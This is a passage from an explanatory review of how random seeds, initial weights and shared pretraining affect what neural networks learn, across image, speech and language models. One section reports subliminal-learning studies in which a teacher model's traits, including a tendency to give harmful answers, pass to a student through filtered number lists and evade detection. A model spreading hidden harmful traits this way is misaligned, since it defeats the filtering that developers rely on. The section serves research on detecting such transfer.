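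The results for fine-tuning were mixed. A ResNet-50 pretrained longer on one set of photographs was less sensitive when fine-tuned on another, but language models did not always follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a public series of BERT models, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining, and fine-tuned them on several text classification tasks. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw signs of the same effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on school mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining can fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes fragile, but they did not test this. A developer therefore can't assume that longer pretraining makes the result of fine-tuning more repeatable.

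### How long the scale of the initial weights matters

Starting points from different seeds can also share general features, most obviously the overall size of the weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 25 different scales of initial weights, with ten seeds at each. They averaged the test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, and they call the difference between the highest and lowest averages "initialisation memory".

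Under plain SGD with a low learning rate of 0.001 and 128 images per batch, every scale gave training accuracy above 99.5%. But test accuracy was 85.0% from the smallest scale and 58.6% from the largest, a gap of 26.5 points before rounding. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

With the same learning rate and batch size, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay in this comparison, so weight decay can't explain its small spread. With other settings, SGD could match or beat these optimisers. A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered images reduced the spread to 0.0 points and gave 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study.

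Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes through the data is the wrong measure of how long a network has had to lose the influence of its start. For plain SGD they propose a sum over all the steps,

T = (1/b) Σ η²

where b is the batch size and η the learning rate at each step. The reasoning comes from the nearly conserved difference w₁² − w₂² in the two-weight network. Each step shrinks it by a fraction proportional to η² times the squared error, and the noise from random batches, whose variance is proportional to 1/b, stops that error from settling at zero.

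The table compares the measured spread with this sum for seven versions of the experiment. Das and colleagues give three of the sums, and the other four follow from the same formula. None of the sums accounts for the gradual lowering of the learning rate during each run.

| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Passes through the data | T | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
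| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | About 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily as T rises. The fifth and sixth rows have quite different settings but similar spreads because their sums are similar. The 5,000-pass run had little effect because its steps were so small that even 17 times as many added up to very little.

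The corresponding sum for weight decay is λ Σ η, where λ is the decay strength. With 128 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.01, the sum was 0.94 for λ = 0.001, and a spread of 17.4 points remained. For λ = 0.005, the sum was 4.7 and the remaining spread was less than one point. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 39% of their initial values in the first case and 1% in the second.

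For Adam-type optimisers, the proposed sum is simply Σ η, because these optimisers do not conserve w₁² − w₂² even approximately. This part is less convincing, because an optimiser that does not conserve one quantity can still conserve another. For example, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each slope moves both weights in the two-weight network equally, so it conserves w₁ − w₂. From (2, 0.1) it ends near (2.33, 0.43), further from (1, 1) than gradient descent does. Das and colleagues present the sums as a way to organise the results and do not claim a theorem for real networks. The measured spreads for Adam, AdamW and Muon are better evidence than the explanation.

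The experiment also used only one dataset and one family of networks, all with batch normalisation, which rescales the signal reaching each unit. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, multiplying the weights by 25 leaves the function unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Because the weights are also 25 times larger, the proportional change from each SGD step is 625 times smaller. Part of the 26.5-point spread may therefore reflect how far the weights could move in training, which would make the spread a weaker guide to networks without batch normalisation.

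Initialisation memory measures the effect of scale after averaging over seeds. A spread of zero means that every scale gives the same average accuracy, but two seeds at the same scale could still end in different basins and disagree about individual images.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared start can also leave a trace that ordinary test scores don't reveal. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found one by training language models on each other's outputs:

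1. Take a language model and give it a trait, for example by telling it in its instructions that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write data that has nothing to do with the trait, such as lists of numbers.
3. Filter out anything in the wrong format or with a visible connection to the trait.
4. Fine-tune the original model on what remains. This is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

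According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*, students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step maths solutions, and in both open and commercial model families. Teachers that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

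The trait passed from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. This suggests that the numbers didn't carry some hidden meaning about owls, which any capable model might have learned. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because the two were trained from the same checkpoint. The shared starting point in these experiments was a pretrained model, so the results apply to models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and don't show that two models pretrained separately would have anything in common.

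Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the shared start and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small amount of training. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs at θ₀, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every weight. For any input x, the teacher's output is then approximately

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + JΔ

The student begins at θ₀ and learns to match this output. With squared error, ½‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + Δ)‖², its first step of gradient descent is η JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

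Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. The teacher's change may itself have been a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that falls when the model praises owls. In that case, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though owls never appear in the student's data.

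A network with three weights shows the effect. It has one hidden unit, h = w·x, and two outputs, a visible one, u·h, and a trait, v·h. Teacher and student both start with all three weights at 1, and training changes only w. The teacher learns to give a trait output of 2 for the input 1, which moves its w to 2. The student then learns to match the teacher's visible output for the input 5, which is 10. The student's visible output starts at 5, so training moves its w to 2 as well. Its trait output for the input 1 is now also 2, although its training data included neither that input nor any trait output. Here J is 5 and Δ is 1, so ‖JΔ‖² is 25.

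If the student's v had started at −1, the same data would still move w from 1 to 2, but the student's trait output for the input 1 would go from −1 to −2, away from the teacher's. Another model can learn the teacher's numbers without acquiring the trait, because the trait depends on how the visible and invisible outputs are connected inside the network.

### Which part of the start has to match

The three-weight network also suggests that not every weight has to match. If the student begins with w at −3 but has the same u and v as the teacher, it still ends with w at 2 and copies the trait. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a network for handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers and two sets of outputs, one for the ten digits and an auxiliary set with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student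 then learned to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

If the student shared all the teacher's initial weights, it learned to recognise digits without seeing one in training. Cloud and colleagues had reported this too, in an experiment that, according to Brockers and colleagues, used only strictly shared starts. Brockers and colleagues then gave parts of the student new random weights:

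- With new hidden layers, the student learned less efficiently, but with enough auxiliary outputs it could still learn to classify digits.
- With new weights into the auxiliary outputs, it learned very little.
- With new weights into the digit outputs, its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

The effect also persisted when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network of similar size. It failed when the student's first hidden layer was much too narrow or much too wide. When both networks had very wide last hidden layers, the student failed even when it shared all its initial weights with the teacher, mainly because its auxiliary output weights drifted during training.

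Brockers and colleagues conclude that compatible output layers matter but closely matched starts are unnecessary. In their experiments, though, the output layers were compatible because teacher and student shared those layers' initial random weights. So the result narrows down which part of the start has to match, but doesn't show that networks with nothing in common can transfer traits. The experiments also didn't include language models, where the same output layer produces both the numbers and the word "owl".

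In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a language model it loves an animal shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction. Fine-tuning a student model on numbers generated by the first model shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Reversing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour, and adding the direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, reproduced the trait. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why the numbers rarely pass the trait to a different model.

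Some of their findings limit how far the theorem can explain the effect. The theorem is about plain gradient descent, but in their language models plain SGD failed to transfer the trait and Adam succeeded. A few weights had very large gradients, and under SGD these outweighed the small, consistent signal from the teacher. The theorem guarantees only that the inner product isn't negative, not that it is large enough to matter. Traits also transferred only when Blank and colleagues trained a small set of added weights (a method known as LoRA), not when they fine-tuned the whole model. Four of the 16 animals they tried on Qwen2.5 didn't transfer at all, and adding those animals' directions to the model didn't change its preferences either.

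The match between the teacher's and student's starting points need not involve anything meaningful. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama.

### Seed fingerprints in language models

Subliminal learning shows what survives fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model. Two papers address a separate question, whether the random weights from before pretraining leave a trace. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying a language model by the biases of its random initialization. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains where those biases come from and tests how long they last.

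An untrained transformer can already predict some tokens much more often than others. When Li and colleagues gave one with 1.2 billion weights 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, it predicted the same token 6.35% of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. With another seed, it predicted a different token most often, 10.20% of the time.

The cause is the asymmetry of activation functions such as ReLU, which makes a unit's average output positive. The next layer's random weights turn these averages into a shift in the same direction for every input. In a simplified network, two unrelated inputs have an average cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, and the similarity approaches 1 as more layers are added. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over the sequence, which cancels what differs between tokens and keeps what they share. The favoured token is usually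 the one whose vector lies closest to the common direction.

To test whether the bias survives training, Li and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of two models on the same random inputs. They selected the positions with the highest average activation in both models, measured how closely the two models' values at each position correlated across the inputs, and tested whether the correlations were higher than chance. They trained four 12-layer models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with the same data in the same order.

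Each trained model matched its own random start, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. Pairing trained models with the starts of other seeds gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.43, all above the threshold of 0.01. One model still matched its start after further training on children's stories or on computer code. Four older fingerprinting methods did not distinguish the seeds.

The correlations are small, their distribution overlaps with that of unrelated models, and the test combines many of them. The test also uses random inputs and examines a hidden layer, so it shows that a trace of the starting point is still detectable, but not that this trace affects answers to real questions. The tests on models with seven billion weights compared Llama 2 with fine-tuned versions of itself, so they provide no evidence about random seeds at that size.

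*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can detect small statistical differences between the outputs of models trained on the same data. In that work, the seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, so a difference between models trained with different seeds need not come from the initial weights.

### Which features last under which recipes

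Two of these studies seem to conflict on the effects of Adam and weight decay. Das and colleagues found that both reduce the influence of the starting point, but Kwok and colleagues found that both make ResNet-20 more sensitive to small changes in it. Larger batches, a longer warmup and a wider, shallower network made it less sensitive, though even combining the longer warmup with the wider, shallower network did not remove the barriers caused by changes at step zero.

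The studies measured different things, so both findings can be true. A training recipe can bring networks from every initial scale to the same average accuracy and still lead two networks with almost identical initial weights to different basins. The scale of the initial weights has a lasting effect on accuracy mainly under SGD with small steps and little or no weight decay, which is not how developers train large models. Under every recipe that Kwok and colleagues tried, the exact initial weights and the order of the data together help determine the basin. After early training, the network's current weights largely determine it.

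A language model's random initial weights leave a trace that is still detectable after 10 billion tokens of training, though it has no known effect on behaviour. Shared pretrained weights leave a much larger trace. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can remain similar enough internally that one picks up a preference from the other by training on lists of numbers the other generated. This can happen at least with an Adam-type optimiser, and in Blank and colleagues' experiments it happened only with LoRA. Filtering the data may not remove an unwanted trait, so a developer who trains a model on another model's outputs has reason to check whether the two share an ancestor.

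## Experiments that repeat training with new random seeds

A developer usually trains a large model once and doesn't see what the same recipe would have produced with another seed. With smaller models, researchers can repeat the run with new seeds while keeping the architecture, data and training settings fixed. They check that the finished networks do equally well on held-out data, then test them on inputs unlike those data. If the results differ widely, the recipe did not determine how the networks behave on such inputs, and the held-out scores did not show the difference.

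Suppose we repeatedly train the earlier network, a·x₁ + b·x₂, on data in which the two inputs always agree, using a new seed each time to draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Every run ends with zero loss on held-out data of the same kind. But the network's output for the input (1, 0) is 0.5 plus half the starting difference between a and b, so it has a standard deviation of about 0.71 across seeds.

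If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 instead, the outputs for (1, 0) have a standard deviation of 0.014, and nearly every run outputs a value close to 0.5. If the intended function was x₁ alone, these outputs are all wrong by about 0.5. A narrow spread across seeds is therefore not evidence that the networks learned the intended function, although a wide spread is evidence that training did not fully determine what they learned.

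### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies shared BERT's pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small new output layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on MNLI's held-out examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

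McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect networks that rely on simple rules of thumb. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, as in the earlier dog and cat example. The table shows the accuracy on five kinds of pair where this rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| What makes the rule fail | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
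|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The seed made a large difference in the first four rows and almost none in the last. Every copy failed on passive sentences, so that mistake came from the pretrained weights, the training data or the recipe, which all the copies shared. Repeating the training would not have exposed this mistake, because comparing runs reveals only what varies between them.

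*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that grouping these 100 copies by their scores on such pairs gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by the loss barriers described earlier. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive minima, and that small chance differences determine which one a copy reaches. To reduce the spread among copies, they propose architectures with stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

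### The same pattern in images, medicine and speech

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use, where the model that does best on the training data may be unsuitable in use. An underspecified pipeline could return a suitable model, but nothing in the pipeline ensures that it will.

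*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports experiments in several fields. In one, 50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with different seeds had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs. On photographs with added blur, pixelation or other damage, the spread in accuracy was orders of magnitude wider on some tests. A classifier that did well on one type of damage did not necessarily do well on another. Much larger classifiers, pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned with different seeds, showed a similar pattern.

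The medical experiments tested changes that a hospital could easily encounter. Models that detected eye disease from retinal photographs varied more in accuracy between seeds on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test images. Models that recognised skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed. In language tasks, the seed affected how much a model relied on associations between gender and occupation.

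In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser that connects an audio encoder to a language model with two billion parameters. They trained it on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings with six different seeds. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points across seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, the share varied by 8.57 points. The seed with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

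All six runs began with the same weights, so differences between them could come only from the order of the data, dropout, and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, at least 78% of the spread remained on each of the four fairness measures they checked, so the order of the data was probably the main cause. Training on 960 hours of more varied data reduced the effect of the seed on most measures but did not remove it. Training for three passes through the 460 hours instead of one slightly increased the spread.

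### How much of the spread is sampling noise?

A test set is a sample, so two equally good networks can get different scores by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that such chance differences account for most of the variation between ordinary, fully trained image classifiers. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for several lengths of time, with 60,000 seeds for each. After 64 passes through the data, the highest- and lowest-scoring runs were 1.4 percentage points apart on the 10,000 test images.

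Jordan split the test images in half to check whether the highest-scoring runs were really better. The top quarter of runs on the first half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the second, so choosing a seed by its test score would have gained almost nothing on new images.

He could also estimate the real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If a run's error on one image says nothing about its errors on others, the variance of its test error is

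(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of images. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The difference between the two variances, 0.149² − 0.145², is about 0.0012, and its square root is about 0.03 points. Apart from a negligible correction, this is how Jordan estimates the spread in accuracy on the distribution that the test images came from.

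| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimate for the underlying distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For tasks with two classes, Jordan shows that some noise is unavoidable if the runs are jointly well calibrated, meaning that among the images that a share q of the runs put in the first class, a share q really belong there. The average error rate on those images is then 2q(1 − q), and each image adds half that, q(1 − q), to the sum in the formula. The variance of the test score is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points even if every seed is equally good.

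Networks with equal accuracy can compute different functions. About 36% of Jordan's fully trained networks classified one difficult test image correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. Jordan also cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many images as each one misclassifies. In medical imaging, the seed can determine the diagnosis for a patient with a difficult scan, even though it hardly affects average accuracy.

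Jordan's argument does not refute the out-of-distribution differences either, and his own measurements support them. He trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and used the same method to estimate the spread in their true accuracy, excluding sampling noise. The spread was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 points for sketches of the same kinds of object. He lists such shifts in the data and unstable training, such as the BERT-large runs, as exceptions to his conclusion, and says the reason for the larger spread is unknown.

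One plausible reason is that a single learned rule can determine a network's answers on many unusual examples. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, and each network has an even chance of getting any given pair right. If the errors are independent, the networks' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If each network applies one rule to every pair, and half the networks have the right rule, the standard deviation is 50 points. Among the 100 copies of BERT, the standard deviation was 17 points, which is far too large for independent errors on a test of that size.

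A larger test set is another way to check whether differences between seeds are real, because it reduces sampling noise without removing real differences. Ginjala and colleagues compared error rates for speakers with different accents by dividing the highest rate by the lowest. When they enlarged the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings fell by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation of the ratio across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

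### A lottery in pretraining

The copies of BERT and the speech models shared their pretrained weights. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the pretraining itself 278 times. They could do this because they used a transformer with only six layers and trained it on data describing an artificial world.

The world consists of 5,175 cities on a flat map. Each city appears in the text only as a code such as p_6400. The pretraining data contain the results of seven kinds of geometric calculation, such as the distance between two cities, but never the cities' coordinates. A network can predict this text well if it infers the cities' locations. Each seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data.

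Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on the new task of finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test for generalisation mixed cities from the two groups, and answers within 10° counted as correct. Guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, because networks pretrained without any statements linking the two groups could reach 0.20.

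The final pretraining losses of the 278 networks all lay within a 5% band, but their scores on the mixed cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 passed the threshold, and 15 reached 0.30. Most networks, including many that failed on the mixed cities, did well on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, where the median accuracy was 0.89.

Networks with lower pretraining loss generalised somewhat better, but the correlation of −0.41 between loss and score was too weak to identify the good runs. The 27 networks with the lowest loss included two of the best 15, about as many as the one or two expected from a random choice of 27. To compare networks at equal loss, Yang and Park also took checkpoints from 266 runs at almost exactly the same held-out loss. After a shorter fine-tuning, their scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

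The spread came mainly from pretraining. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores. They also took ten runs and paired each run's initial weights with the data orders of the other nine. Reusing a successful run's initial weights or data order did not reproduce its success. This agrees with the previous section's evidence that initial weights and data order act together, but with only one run per combination, Yang and Park could have missed a weak separate effect.

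### Copying the representation or the outputs

Yang and Park suspected that the difference lay in the networks' internal representation, the pattern of activations with which each one encodes a city. They took a network that generalised well as the teacher and continued the pretraining of a poor one, the student, with an extra term in its loss:

‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h(x; θ) is the list of activations after the fifth layer for the text x. The term pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's, and it remained during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained students to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same pretraining text. The third student in the table had pretraining that never linked the two groups of cities.

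| Treatment | Poor run A | Poor run B | Run with the groups kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying the outputs made the students' predictions more like the teacher's. For the first two students, the KL divergence fell by more than half, and the share of positions with the same most likely token rose from 81% to 83% or 84%. But the students had little to copy, because they and the teacher already behaved much alike on the pretraining text. The comparison doesn't rule out passing on the ability through other outputs. A teacher's answers about mixed cities, for example, might contain information that its outputs on pretraining text lack. In subliminal learning, outputs passed on a trait, but mainly between models that started from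 the same weights, and these networks started from different ones.

The ability also didn't last without the extra term. When that term was active only before fine-tuning, one student reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Fine-tuning apparently distorted the copied representation.

It is also unclear exactly what makes a good teacher. When Yang and Park used 274 different networks to teach one student, the student's results had a correlation of 0.70 with the teachers' own scores after a gentler fine-tuning that limited changes to the representation. In a smaller comparison with 29 teachers, the students' gains did not follow the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning. A network's success after ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends both on what it learned in pretraining and on how much of that the fine-tuning destroys.

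In a separate version of the experiment, networks that received the true coordinates of every city as an additional internal signal scored 0.90 on mixed cities, compared with 0.17 for networks that received none. Networks that received another city's coordinates for each city also scored 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct coordinates and not from having a distinct label for each city.

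### The replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia has ten versions with different seeds at each of two of the sizes they used, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city is in. They tested whether the models could name a person's country when training had given those two facts separately but had never stated the person's country. Guessing would score 0.05.

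With ordinary fine-tuning, the ten smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the ten larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54. Copying the representation of a strong seed into the weakest small model raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40. As a control, Yang and Park held the weak model's activations close to their original values, and it scored only 0.26. For the larger models, which have 24 layers, copying from layers 20 and 22 scored higher than the same control in 22 of 24 settings.

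Copying at early layers gave no benefit beyond the control. In their first attempt with the larger model, the researchers copied from layers 8 and 12 with a stronger pull, but the results were never better than the control's. They chose the successful settings after that failure, so an independent repetition would be useful. Copying outputs raised student-teacher agreement on next tokens to at least 92% but hardly changed the test score.

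This replication supports the claim about copying representations in real language models, although the fine-tuning facts were still artificial. Ten models per size are too few to confirm that pretraining loss fails to identify the good seeds. The artificial world of cities may also exaggerate the role of chance, because its data left most networks without a usable joint map, whereas ordinary text offers many overlapping clues to the same fact. Yang and Park also found no measurement of a pretrained network that reliably predicts how it will generalise. The best measurement they tried, a test of whether a linear readout can already recover the new task's answers from the activations, missed about half of the 15 best runs.

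### How similar language models from different seeds become

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, present the runs behind those ten seeds. They trained 45 new models, which with the original Pythia models gives ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly consistent across seeds of the same size. On four of the eight benchmarks, however, every model did about as well as guessing, so agreement there is not informative.

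On the other four, only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked, so the loss curve showed a sign of trouble, unlike in Yang and Park's world of cities. These two runs might also account for some of the wider range among the larger Pythia models in the fine-tuning experiment.

Models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. At the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, two models with that κ choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias,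 the same objection Jordan made in a different setting.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full next-token probabilities. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and calculated the average KL divergence between pairs of models at many points in training. They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gives nearly equal probability to all tokens, so the models differ little and hardly change.
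2. From step 16 to step 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they begin to use the context.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

Larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. The smallest models hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they began.

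The loss fell throughout, even in the third phase. Two models can improve while their predictions diverge if they learn different things first. Suppose one has learned which word follows "New York" and the other has learned which word follows "at the end". Each has a lower loss than it did when it predicted only from word frequencies, but their predictions now differ in both contexts.

The models converged on average, but not equally on all tokens. They agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues used a sample of only 4,662 tokens of English text, but this pattern would be expected if the loss constrains predictions least where training data are scarce.

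Differences between seeds also appear on ordinary held-out text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and combined the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. Three combined models, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower loss than the researchers predict for a single model of unlimited size. Combining them would have changed nothing if all the seeds had produced the same function. Training on so few tokens is unusual, and models trained on more data may differ less.

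At a larger scale, the evidence is mostly benchmark scores. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the initial weights or the data order can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to reverse a comparison between two architectures. But on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, sampling noise alone could produce a gap of that size, so these scores don't show that one seed gave a better model.

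### When the seed matters

A developer who cares only about a fully trained image classifier's average accuracy on data like the training data can mostly ignore the seed. The seed matters more when several rules fit the training data and the test result depends on which one the network learned, as when the test swaps subjects and objects or uses images from a new type of camera. It also matters for individual decisions and for small groups of people. In Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, the error rate for Black speakers in one collection varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual uncertainty estimate, from a single run, gave an interval only 1.76 points wide.

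Fine-tuning from a shared model doesn't remove the variation between seeds, since some of the widest spreads come from runs with nearly or exactly the same starting weights. Larger models may vary less on ordinary text, where the larger Pythia models reconverged. But when Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter speech model and three seeds, the spread was still 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten language models with seven billion parameters each, pretrained from different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public. None of these experiments repeats the pretraining of a model close in size to today's leading ones.

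The number of seeds limits what even a good experiment can rule out. In the world of cities, 15 of 278 networks reached a score of 0.30. Someone who trained only ten networks would have about a 57% chance of seeing none that reached that score. The same arithmetic applies to rare bad outcomes. If ten runs all pass a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A developer would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of runs.

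## Experiments that find solutions by other means

Repeated runs show where ordinary training ends up, but not what other solutions were available. Researchers have therefore looked for low-loss networks by scrambling the labels, starting from deliberately bad weights, guessing weights at random and using very different optimisers. They found that networks with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy are easy to make, which raises the question of why ordinary training seldom produces them.

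### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one. The labels then had no relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising 50,000 arbitrary answers. The researchers used the same training settings as for the true labels, without weight decay or data augmentation.

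| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted more than 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, that is 103,072 weights, while the networks in the table all have more than a million.

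Theorists had explained good generalisation by limits on what a class of models can fit. If a class can't fit noise, a model from it that fits the training data has probably found a real pattern. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. For networks like these it is close to its maximum of 1, so it guarantees nothing about how well they generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the result as a puzzle, because the networks generalise well without forming a simple class.

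Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on datasets in which only some of the labels were random. The networks again fitted the whole training set, including the images whose labels were still correct, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Discarding the wrongly labelled images leaves a correctly labelled dataset and a network that fits it perfectly but does badly on new images. A network trained on entirely random labels is not an example of such a bad solution, because it does not fit the true labels.

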